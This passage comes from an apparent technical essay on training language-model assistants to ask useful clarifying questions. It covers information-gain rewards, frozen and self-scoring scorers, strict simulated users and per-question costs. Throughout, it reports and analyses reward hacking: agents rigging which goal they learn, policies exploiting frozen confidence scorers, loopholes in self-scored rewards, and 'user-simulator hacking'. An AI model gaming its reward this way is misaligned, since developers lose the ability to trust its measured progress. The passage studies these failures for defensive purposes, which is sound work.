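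Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easy to succeed at and earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the process by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child still influences it, because whenever the parents would disagree, the choice of parent determines the answer.

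Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid-world version of this story, and the agents made both of the mistakes that worry developers of chat assistants. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still went to ask her, because only an answer on record counted. The pointless question reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked nobody and went for the banker's money. It valued this plan at 4.9. Under the goal it had avoided learning about, the plan was worth −0.1, and the agent could have earned 0.9. The agents had only 36 possible states, so the results illustrate the logic but don't show how often language models behave like this.

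The parallel with the entropy teacher isn't exact, because the child gains by steering towards an easier goal, while the teacher gained from certainty and had no obvious reason to favour one type over the other. But both cases have the same defect, since what the student ended up saying depended on how the teacher behaved.

As a fix, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward to something the agent can't influence. For example, an agent can safely be told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, but not whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, because the agent could write that goal itself. If the goal has to be set later, the agent can pursue the one the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on.

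A simulated user's profile is written before the conversation, so nothing said in the conversation can change it. The accuracy rewards are based on this profile, so a teacher that talks a student out of a preference for stories loses reward. Real users don't come with such a profile, and they also change their minds for good reasons. For example, an assistant that mentions that Monday costs twice as much may lead someone to choose Tuesday, and a reward tied to the original answer would count this as a failure.

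### Checking a scorer

An unriggable belief is a martingale, meaning that if the scorer updates correctly, its average belief after the next reply equals its current belief, whatever the model asks. Developers can test for this property. In the teaching task, if half the students prefer stories, the average final belief in "hands-on" should stay near one half. An average near 95% would show that something had gone wrong, even if no one knew any individual student's preference.

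*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to measure how far language models entrench themselves in their existing opinions as they reason. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to an agent's beliefs by fitting a line to the changes:

Δb = β₁b + β₀ + error

For a rational agent, β₁ is 0. A positive β₁ means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, and a negative β₁ means over-reaction. The paper warns that noise in the measured beliefs biases the test. If a random error makes a belief look too high, the next change looks like a fall, which resembles over-reaction.

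The test can detect when the model has swayed the scorer, but it can't show that the scorer learns anything, because a scorer whose judgment never changes passes too.

### Scoring with the policy's own probabilities

A reward based on the true answer still needs a model to supply the probabilities. Using the policy itself takes the least extra compute, because it is already loaded and has processed the conversation.

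Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), did this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. After each search, the software appends the correct answer to the record so far and reads off the probability that the policy gives to each of its tokens. The reward for the turn is the rise in the typical token probability:

r_t = p_t − p_(t−1), where p_t = exp[(1/L) Σ_j log π(a_j | record up to turn t, a_<j)]

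The tokens of the correct answer are a_1 to a_L. The final turn instead earns an outcome reward, the F1 score of the answer. Because the software supplies the correct answer, a useful search can earn a reward even when every attempt in the group ends in a wrong answer.

The table gives the average F1 on seven sets of questions.

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
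| Outcome only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the middle row that their reward "is not subject to reward hacking", because a flawed reward would usually collapse without an outcome reward. The result is good evidence that the reward didn't collapse here, but weaker evidence that it would work with users. The reward and the test use the same kind of correct answer, and users, unlike a search engine, may agree with a leading question out of politeness. F1 also doesn't count wasted searches, so a model could make many without lowering its score.

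Agents can also collect information gain and still fail to answer correctly. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards information gain in agents that read evidence before answering. Attempts that ended in a correct answer collected 4.06 on average, compared with 2.10 for wrong answers and 2.97 for answers in an invalid format. The paper cautions that the higher figure for correct answers may partly reflect easier questions.

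A better reason than saving compute for using the policy's own probabilities is that a question's usefulness depends on what the asker already knows. If the policy learns during training that customers of a certain airline nearly always fly on Fridays, it no longer needs to ask them for the day, but a scorer frozen before training would keep rewarding the question. Deng and colleagues similarly argue that the policy is supposed to reduce its own uncertainty, so its own probabilities are the ones to measure, although they accept that any capable language model could do the scoring.

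Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, make the same case with evidence from Twenty Questions. They reward the policy by the increase in the logarithm of its belief in the secret word, add a reward for winning, and penalize long games. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way found the word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for the same model trained without the belief reward and 14.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

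Auzina and colleagues count any fall in belief as zero, so a model could in theory earn reward by lowering the belief and then raising it again. If the belief drops from 0.2 to 0.05 and recovers, the recovery earns ln 4, or about 1.4, although the model has learned nothing. The policy doesn't seem to have used this loophole. Repeated questions and long games became rarer during training, and they declined faster with the belief reward than without it, perhaps because the penalties for redundancy and length discouraged the strategy.

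Self-scoring has another loophole. If the reward is the rise in the policy's confidence after a reply, the policy can earn more by being less confident beforehand. Deng and colleagues treat the score as a fixed number when they update the model, so training doesn't directly optimize those probabilities, but every update still changes the weights that produce them. When they tracked the two confidence levels separately, the policy's confidence in the user's goal before asking fluctuated without a clear trend, while its confidence after the reply increasingly exceeded it. In that run, at least, the reward seems to have grown because the replies were more informative.

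### A frozen scorer

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) object to self-scoring because the reward changes whenever the policy does. Their method, CIGAsk, takes its probabilities from a frozen copy of the model instead.

The main test uses questions about company accounts, some of which are ambiguous. The model can ask up to three questions, and GPT-4o plays the user. In one example, the user asks for the operating loss carryforward, a tax item, and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for "more context", gets no useful information and answers 131,028. The trained model asks which period the user means, is told 2019, and gives the correct figure, 73,260.

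The reward for a question is

IG_t = log P_ref(y* | h_t) − log P_ref(y* | h_t without the user's reply)

P_ref is the frozen model's probability, y* is the correct answer, and h_t is the conversation including the latest reply. The software limits the result to between −0.5 and 2 nats. The outcome reward is the F1 score of the final answer. Training also uses a separate bonus, based on labels of which requests are ambiguous, so that the model learns when to ask.

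Li and colleagues' baseline leaves out the user's reply but keeps the question. Deng and colleagues leave out both because the user's goal doesn't depend on what the model asks. But reading a question can change a language model's probabilities even before the user replies. Suppose the scorer gives the correct date a probability of 0.02, because it allows for many other dates. A question that lists four options, including the right one, raises this to 0.2, and the reply raises it to 0.9. Ignoring the division by length, Deng and colleagues' formula gives a reward of ln 45, or 3.8 nats, of which 2.3 come from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues' formula rewards only the change due to the reply, which is ln 4.5, or 1.5 nats.

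Under the first formula, a model could earn reward by including likely answers in its questions. Armstrong and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a program that earns reward when users enter the right password has a reason to tell them the password.

Li and colleagues tested whether freezing matters by training a 7-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the scorer. The last column shows a separate run with no information-gain reward.

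| | Frozen scorer | Current policy as scorer | No information-gain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on all requests | 0.795 | 0.607 | 0.744 |
| F1 where the model asked a question | 0.768 | 0.359 | 0.700 |
| Asked when the request was ambiguous | 87.3% | 23.3% | 76.3% |
| Asked when the request was clear | 26.0% | 9.8% | 16.7% |

The frozen scorer did much better than the current policy. But scoring with the current policy also did much worse than using no information-gain reward, which is odd because several other teams have trained successfully with the policy's own probabilities. IGPO, the Twenty Questions study, *InfoPO* and *A²TGPO* (2026), a follow-up to IGPO, all did so.

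Every figure comes from a single random seed, so one unlucky run could account for much of the gap. In the failed run, the model seems to have learned very little, rather than to have hacked the reward. Its average reward hardly rose, from 0.47 early in training to 0.53 late in training, and its F1 of 0.607 is close to the 0.581 it scored before reinforcement learning, when it never asked anything.

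Li and colleagues attribute the difference to drift in the scorer, but drift alone doesn't explain it. Nearly the same version of the policy scores all the attempts in a group, and the method then normalises those scores within the group. Normalising would cancel any change that raised or lowered all the scores together, so drift does harm only if it changes which questions score best. That could happen if, for instance, the policy became so sure of its guesses that replies no longer affected them, but the published figures don't show whether this happened. The obvious next step would be to repeat the comparison with several seeds.

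### When freezing makes things worse

Freezing the model that scores confidence doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only the model's confidence in its own output as the reward. They measured confidence as how far the model's next-token predictions were from treating all tokens as equally likely. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a test of competition problems, close to the 63.6% it reached with a reward based on correct answers. So a reward for confidence can work where confident answers tend to be right. But the policy learned to exploit the confidence scores when they came from a frozen model, which didn't happen when they came from the current policy.

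The two rewards differ in who writes the text that earns them, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Li and colleagues'. In the mathematics task, the policy writes everything the scorer rates. Because the scorer is frozen, its errors don't change, and the policy can keep trying different texts until one exploits them. In CIGAsk, the policy writes only the question. The simulated user writes the reply, and the reward depends on whether that reply makes a known correct answer more likely, so the policy has far fewer ways to exploit the scorer.

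| | Reward refers to the truth | Reward for confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen scorer | CIGAsk: better answers than with no information-gain reward | Wan and colleagues' entropy teacher steered its students; Zhao and colleagues' policy exploited the scorer |
| Current policy as scorer | IGPO and Twenty Questions: clear gains; CIGAsk's variant: a loss | Zhao and colleagues: gains in mathematics |

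Both studies that froze the scorer without tying the reward to the truth went wrong, so tying the reward to the truth looks more important than freezing the scorer.

### What a frozen scorer can't fix

A frozen scorer still requires a correct answer. CIGAsk, IGPO, the Twenty Questions study and Deng and colleagues' method all compare the model's beliefs with an answer someone has written down. Writing one down is easy for questions about a table of accounts, harder for a flight that a real person is still deciding on, and perhaps impossible for a request such as "help me write a speech for my sister's wedding", where many results would do. Wang and colleagues name the need for a correct answer as the main limitation of IGPO.

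The scorer also keeps whatever errors it started with. For example, if a user wants the percentage change between two years, asking which years makes it possible to calculate the right answer. But a small scorer that can't do the calculation will barely raise its probability of the correct digits once it has the years, so a good question earns almost no reward. A policy that learned to do the calculation during training would have raised that probability more.

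Any scorer that uses the probability of a text also gives extra weight to facts that are hard to predict letter by letter. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange earns −0.05, because the answer only repeats information the model already had. Asking how the customer wants to pay earns 0.65, because the answer contains a gift card number. The payment question should score higher, but much of its reward probably comes from a string of digits that no model could have predicted. An answer such as "leather" might matter just as much to the customer but would earn less.

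The frozen scorer can score only the reply it receives, so it cannot detect a good question when the simulated user answers wrongly. Li and colleagues repeated their training with smaller models playing the user. With a 7-billion-parameter user, F1 was 0.783, almost as high as with GPT-4o, but with a 3-billion-parameter user it fell to 0.677. When they checked eight ambiguous requests by hand, the 7-billion-parameter model had answered all eight in line with what the user meant, and the 3-billion-parameter model only one. Asked which expense the user was interested in, the 3-billion-parameter model named research and development when the user meant selling and administrative costs.

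## Simulated users that give too much away

The simulated user holds the hidden information and writes the replies, so its replies determine which questions earn an information reward. Good questions look useless when it answers wrongly, and bad questions look good when it is too helpful.

In the flight example, suppose the user wants to leave on Tuesday from Oakland. The table shows how a helpful simulator and a strict one might reply. The reward is the increase, in nats, in the log-probability that a perfect scorer assigns to the right trip, starting from eight equally likely trips.

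| Question | Helpful simulator | Reward | Strict simulator | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me more?" | "Sure! I'd like to leave on Tuesday, from Oakland." | 2.1 | "Just do what I asked." | 0 |
| "Which date?" | "Tuesday, please. I'm flying from Oakland." | 2.1 | "Tuesday." | 1.4 |

With the helpful simulator, both questions earn a reward of ln 8, so training doesn't favor the targeted one. An outcome reward wouldn't favor it either, because the assistant can book the right flight after either reply. The generic question fails only when the user doesn't know what the assistant is missing or won't guess.

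### How the reward depends on the reply

Deng and colleagues' reward compares the model's belief in the user's true goal before and after the exchange:

R = (1/L) [log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x)]

Here G\* is a written description of the goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the reply. Dividing by L keeps long descriptions from earning more than short ones.

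Bayes' theorem makes the simulator's role explicit. If we leave out the division by L and assume that a question alone says nothing about the goal, the reward becomes

R = log [P(A | G\*, x, Q) / P(A | x, Q)]

The numerator is the probability that a user with this goal gives this reply, and the denominator is the probability that users in general give it. The strict simulator replies "Just do what I asked" whatever the trip is, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0. Everyone who wants Tuesday answers "Tuesday", but only a quarter of all users do, so that reply earns ln 4, or about 1.4. The question's wording affects the reward only through the reply it draws.

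### The strict simulator

Deng and colleagues used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, to train a clarifier, a small model (Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters) that works alongside a separate customer-service agent. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier either asks the simulated customer one question or stays silent. Silence earns a reward of 0. The clarifier is trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For each point in a conversation, the training software samples eight outputs from the clarifier, collects the simulated customer's replies and compares the rewards.

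Preliminary runs used an ordinary, cooperative simulator. When the clarifier asked whether there was any additional information, the simulator revealed the next part of the hidden goal, so the clarifier quickly learned to ask vague questions over and over.

The ordinary prompt tells the simulator to reveal information gradually. This probably increased the reward for asking repeated vague questions, even though it seems to guard against leaks, because each question could draw out another fact. If the simulator revealed everything at once, a second vague question would earn nothing.

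Deng and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter prompt for training. The simulated customer gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. If the question is vague, the customer replies "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the clarifier to be more specific. If the clarifier outputs its own template text instead of a question, the customer replies "Who are you talking to?"

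The paper gives no figures comparing the strict simulator with the ordinary one, so we don't know how common the vague questions were or how completely the new prompt removed them. The researchers also tested the finished clarifier with the ordinary prompt, under which vague questions still bring out facts, so the test results can't show that strict training was necessary. Training one clarifier with each prompt and testing each clarifier with both prompts would show whether it was.

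Even a targeted question can draw out more than it asks for. In the shoe exchange from the previous section, the clarifier asked only how the customer wanted to pay. The simulated customer restated the size, colour and material of both pairs before giving the gift card number, and under the formula the question is scored on the whole reply.

### Small gains on small test sets

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on shop tasks only, then paired it with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows averages over the five agents.

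| Clarifier | Success, shop | Success, airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| Untrained, 8 billion parameters | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained, 1.7 billion parameters | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

The paper reports that average success rose by 3.7 points, from 23.6% to 27.3%. The 27.3% looks like an arithmetic error, because the paper's figures for the individual agents average 27.0%, a gain of 3.4 points. The average also gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 shop tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points.

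All five agents improved in both domains, which is encouraging, although they all faced the same tasks. The individual gains are small. For the agent built on Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose by 1.8 points in the shop domain (about two tasks) and 3.0 points in the airline domain (about one or two tasks).

That agent had little room to improve through clarification. Averaged over the two domains, it succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when the request was vague, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and 18.0% when the simulated customer stated every detail in the first message. Most of its failures had causes other than missing information, so the benchmark can't separate excellent questions from fairly good ones. In the airline domain, the agent did better with the clarifier (17.3%) than with full information (16%). Deng and colleagues suggest that agents cope better with details that arrive one at a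 time. That may be true, but the difference is less than one task.

### An ablation that should have changed nothing

The researchers also trained a clarifier without the "before" term, rewarding it only for the log-probability of the goal after the exchange. With the Qwen3-8B agent, average success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%, lower than with no clarifier. They conclude that the model needs the comparison with its earlier belief to learn to ask informative questions.

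The formulas don't support this explanation. All the candidates in a group start from the same conversation, so the "before" term is the same for each of them and drops out when DAPO, like GRPO, subtracts the group's average. The shoe exchange shows this, with silence added as a third candidate:

| Candidate | Log-probability after | Reward (after − before) | Advantage under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
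| Ask how to pay | −2.62 | 0.65 | +1.41 |
| Ask for confirmation | −3.32 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Stay silent | −3.26 | 0 | −0.62 |

Dropping the term lowers every reward by the same 3.26 and leaves the advantages unchanged. The two clarifiers should have received the same training signal, so something else must explain the gap. (This is an inference from the published equations. Deng and colleagues don't discuss the cancellation.)

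After the researchers removed the "before" term, the clarifier asked 2.4 questions per task, compared with 1.3 for the full method. A fixed score for silence wouldn't explain this increase. Silence earns 0 in the full method because the belief doesn't change. If the training software had kept that 0 fixed without the "before" term, silence would have beaten every question, since the other scores were around −3. The advantages in the table would become −0.45, −0.94 and +1.39, and the clarifier should have learned to say almost nothing. A fixed score for malformed questions could also break the cancellation, but the paper doesn't describe one.

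Chance may also explain the gap, which amounts to about three shop tasks and fewer than four airline tasks. Each figure averages three runs, but these seem to be repeated tests of one trained clarifier, not repeated training. Noise in testing is unlikely to double the number of questions, so the two clarifiers probably did learn different habits, perhaps only because training sampled different questions. Training each version several times would show how much of the gap remains.

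The "before" term is still useful because it gives silence a natural score of 0 and would matter to an algorithm that compares rewards from different points in a conversation.

### Swapping the simulator

If a model has learned to exploit one simulator, it should do worse with another. Kong and colleagues tested this with *InfoPO* by training a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They then tested the model with GPT-4o-mini under revised instructions and with the stronger GPT-4.1 under the original ones.

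| Simulated user at test time | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original instructions | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o-mini, revised instructions | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1, original instructions | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

The model's scores didn't fall with the new simulated users, so it had not simply learned one user's quirks. The scores rose most on τ²-Bench, where a simulated customer's own mistakes can make a task fail. But Kong and colleagues don't report any other model's scores with the new users, and a more reliable customer might help any model.

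The experiment also provides little evidence about leaks, because the revised instructions limit what simulated users reveal in some cases and encourage them to reveal more in others. The simulated customers in τ²-Bench reveal only what the current step requires. The simulated programmer in ColBench objects to vague questions but also volunteers further information when the model seems to be making progress.

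For CIGAsk, Li and colleagues trained the model with different simulated users. The 3-billion-parameter user gave wrong replies that made the model's answers less accurate and also led it to ask less often. The model asked a question on 46% of ambiguous requests when trained with that user, compared with 86% when trained with the 7-billion-parameter user and 87% with GPT-4o.

CIGAsk's simulator is also strict. It must keep its replies under 20 words, give only the one detail the model asked for, and answer a request for "more details" with something like "What specifically do you need?" Its prompt tells it that it doesn't know the answer to the financial question and forbids it to mention amounts, so it can explain which year it meant but can't give the result. The researchers varied how well the simulator followed its instructions, but not how strict those instructions were, so neither swap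 tests whether strictness prevents generic questions. The best direct evidence is still Deng and colleagues' unquantified report.

A model can also learn phrasings that reliably draw hints or favourable replies from the particular language model simulating the user, which *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls "user-simulator hacking". In its experiment, the training reward kept rising while the agent's real competence fell. The remedy was to raise the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, from 0.1 to 1.0. Varied replies make it harder for the agent to rely on particular phrasings, but a simulator could still give everything away in different words.

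### Keeping the secret

Instructions alone are a weak safeguard, because language models don't always follow them. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, avoids the problem by not telling the simulator the user's preferences. The simulator works from a fixed to-do list, and the only extra information it can give on request is what the designers wrote in advance. This is safer, but the simulator can't answer a sensible question that the designers didn't foresee.

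*MultiVerse* (2026), another benchmark for assistants, gives its simulator a short list of hidden facts for each task, usually just one. The simulator answers only direct questions about these facts and declines all others. Short lists also make it easier to check replies for mistakes. The paper cites the τ²-Bench audit, which found errors in 40–47% of conversations with the simulator inherited from τ-bench. In a new domain with tighter limits on the user's behaviour, the figure was 16%. Deng and colleagues used their own prompts, so these rates don't carry over directly, but errors on that scale would add a lot of noise to a difference of three points.

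The information a simulated user should withhold depends on the task. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user for mathematics problems has the correct answer and may point out a wrong step, but must never hint at the answer. For writing tasks, it has the author's notes and gives only "the minimum fact needed".

### How real people answer

A strict simulator prevents one kind of cheating, but it isn't necessarily realistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, all talking to the same agent. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a common choice of simulator.

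| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| include a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The person repeatedly told it so, in very few words. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to the wrong reservation.

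The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer information, put up with mistakes and never lose patience. Training with such customers could teach a model that almost any question gets a full and cheerful answer.

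The participants were paid to play a role and were given a written sheet describing what they wanted. Real customers may know less about what they want and may care more about getting it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less like one overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

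### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this directly. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator each copy trained with. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same language model after further training on messages that real people sent to chatbots. Language-model judges scored each conversation, and those scores provided the reward.

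Then 283 people tried the assistants and chose between them. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, even though its reward had risen during training. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57% with the assistant trained on role-play.

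Assistants trained with role-playing simulators of 14 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well on a benchmark of real requests, but enlarging the simulator based on real messages did improve the assistant. Real messages helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing, and the researchers found no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

These results seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' study, where UserLM-8B, a simulator made by a very similar method, resembled people less than most of the prompted models did. It used 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per message, while people used 2.6. Different tasks probably explain the conflict. Both simulators learned from open-ended chats, and Suh and colleagues also tested on such chats, but a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed script. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised simulators were poor at following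 complex instructions. Real messages are therefore most useful when they come from the kind of conversation the assistant will have.

Training a simulator to sound natural can itself lead to reward hacking. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that a simulator rewarded by a flawed measure of naturalness became easier to tell apart from people. The fix was to keep retraining the model that judges naturalness as the simulator changed.

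Suh and colleagues' study shows that the choice of simulator matters to real users. It doesn't show whether that choice changes what an assistant asks, because they rewarded whole conversations rather than individual questions.

### When strictness trains interrogation

A strict simulator could teach a model to question people in ways they dislike. None of these studies tested this, so the risk is an inference from how strict simulators work.

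Under CIGAsk's rule of one detail per reply, a model that asks "When do you want to leave, and from where?" may learn only the date. It then has to ask again, so training doesn't reward combining questions that a person would happily answer together. The simulator also keeps answering, however many narrow questions the model asks.

Strictness also penalises some good open questions. A traveller might mention a wheelchair only when the assistant asks "Is there anything else I should know?" Deng and colleagues' simulator would answer "No, that's all" even if its instructions mentioned one. A model trained on many such false replies learns not to ask the question.

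However, strict training doesn't always make a model ask too many questions. Deng and colleagues' clarifier asked only 1.2 questions per task, fewer than half as many as the larger untrained one. The short replies that Zhou and colleagues recorded also suggest that a simulator that says little is closer to real customers than one that explains everything.

A compromise is to let the simulator answer generic questions some of the time. Suppose a share p of simulated users respond to "Could you tell me more?" with both the date and the airport, and the rest say "Just do what I asked." The question earns p × ln 8 on average, while "Which date?" always earns ln 4, so the generic question earns more only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.3 it earns about 0.6, so training would favour the targeted question without teaching the model that open questions never work. However, the simulator would have to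 reveal both facts at once, because revealing them gradually would let the model collect the reward again by repeating the question.

Developers could estimate p from recordings of real conversations. To find out whether strictness annoys people, they could survey people who had used assistants trained with each kind of simulator. They could reuse questions from Zhou and colleagues' survey, which asked participants whether the agent had asked too many questions and how much effort the answers took.

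## Tying questions to results and charging for them

A strict simulator lowers the reward for vague questions, but the developer still rewards the questions themselves. The alternative is to reward only the result and subtract a penalty for every question. An empty question then reduces the model's reward whatever the user replies, and so does the question about the favourite colour, however many bits of information the answer carries.

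### When a question is worth its cost

The rule follows from the value of information. An assistant should ask if

rise in the chance of success × value of success > cost of the question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an assistant that applies this rule during a conversation, without any training. It estimates the left side for several candidate questions, asks the one whose estimate exceeds its cost by the most, and acts once no question's estimate exceeds its cost.

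In the flight example, let a correct booking be worth 1 and let each question cost the user 0.05.

| Question | Chance of a correct booking | Rise | Rise minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | from 1/8 to 1/2 | 3/8 | +0.325 |
| Airport, once the date is known | from 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | +0.45 |
| Favourite colour, at any point | no change | 0 | −0.05 |

Asking for the date and then the airport before booking earns the assistant a total reward of 0.90, compared with 0.125 for guessing straight away.

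Whether a question is worth asking depends on the value of success as well as on how much the question raises the chance of it. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a correct guess in an animal game was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis 10. A question that raises the chance of success by 0.02 is therefore worth 0.02 in the game and 0.2 in the diagnosis, so with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it is worth asking only in the diagnosis.

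The less reliable the answers, the less often an assistant should ask. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses a choice between two options in which asking a question adds κ to the loss and the answer is wrong with probability ε. An assistant that always asks and believes the answer has an expected loss of κ + ε, so asking beats guessing only if the guess would be wrong with a probability greater than κ + ε. If κ is 0.05 and answers are wrong 10% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 0.15, so an assistant whose guesses are wrong only 10% of the time shouldn't ask.

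Some questions are worth asking even though the answer is predictable. The answer to "Shall I pay now?" may add nothing to what the assistant knows about the trip, but it settles whether the assistant is allowed to pay. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts a change in authorisation alongside changes in belief and in the value of later actions. An answer that changes none of the three can't have positive information value.

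An assistant that looks only one question ahead can also guess when it would do better to ask. Suppose each question subtracts 0.4 from the reward. Asking for the date alone would lower the total from 0.125 to 0.10, so the assistant guesses. But asking for both the date and the airport would raise it to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) names this as a limitation of its own method, which also looks one step ahead.

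That method gives the most direct comparison between rewarding information and rewarding results. The researchers built two versions of an assistant for ambiguous questions. One weighed the expected improvement in the answer against the burden of asking, and the other weighed information gain against that burden. With GPT-5.4-mini, the answers were about equally good in tests where the assistant's answer ended the conversation, but the information-gain version and a similar method based on entropy asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the results-based version. In a second set of tests, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, which often takes no more effort than answering a question. With a small Llama model, only the results-based version asked fewer questions when the user could make corrections.

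### Questions that cost too little or too much

The next table gives the total for four ways of handling the booking at different costs per question.

| Cost per question | Ask nothing | Date | Date and airport | Date, airport and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

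If questions carry no penalty, asking about the colour doesn't lower the reward, so training does not discourage the habit. Any small bonus for questions would then encourage over-asking. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, flags three forms of over-asking: repeating a question, asking about something the task already states, and asking at least three questions for too little improvement. At a penalty of 0.5, though, the best policy is to ask nothing, and the user gets the right flight one time in eight.

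Asking too many questions can also make the result worse. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions their clarifier could ask the simulated customer in each task. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. They blame "context pollution", meaning that redundant exchanges distract the agent. This test had no penalty for asking questions, so a penalty doesn't explain the decline.

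The number of steps per task, counting questions, didn't follow a simple pattern. It fell from 24.2 to 22.1 when the limit went from zero to two, although success didn't improve. It was 26.5 at a limit of six and 23.6 at sixteen, while success kept rising. Beyond sixteen, the number of steps rose again without a matching gain in success. With only 50 airline tasks, some of these changes are probably noise. If the best limit was near sixteen, "intermediate" makes it sound lower than it was. An agent that used all sixteen questions to raise success by six percentage points would have gained less than half a point per question, which few customers would think worth their time.

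A limit is a crude kind of penalty, since questions carry no penalty up to the limit and are forbidden after it. It gives the assistant no guidance on when a booking needs two questions and when it needs none. Dong and colleagues found the same weakness in assistants that asked a fixed number of questions. As that number grew, the assistants' scores, with penalties deducted, first rose and then fell, and the best number depended on the task and the penalty.

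The paper's own cost rule did better, but not in every setting. On a mixture of the animal game and the diagnoses, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the cost rule scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05, against 3.65 for the best of the tuned alternatives. At a cost of 0.20, the best choice was to ask nothing, which scored 0. The cost rule scored −0.96, so it must still have been asking questions that weren't worth their cost. The rule depends on the models' probability estimates, which were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

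### Weak credit for single questions

In training, a reward for the result minus a penalty for each question has a slightly worse version of the problem described at the start. An example is the same four attempts at booking the flight, with a penalty that subtracts 0.05 per question.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Books straight away, wrongly | 0 | −0.49 |
| Asks about the colour, books wrongly | −0.05 | −0.62 |
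| Asks for the date, guesses the wrong airport | −0.05 | −0.62 |
| Asks for both, books correctly | 0.90 | +1.73 |

The useful question about the date still scores no better than the one about the colour, and both now score worse than guessing. Over many groups, asking about the date will help because attempts that include it succeed more often. But the signal is noisy, and the model first has to reach enough successes by chance.

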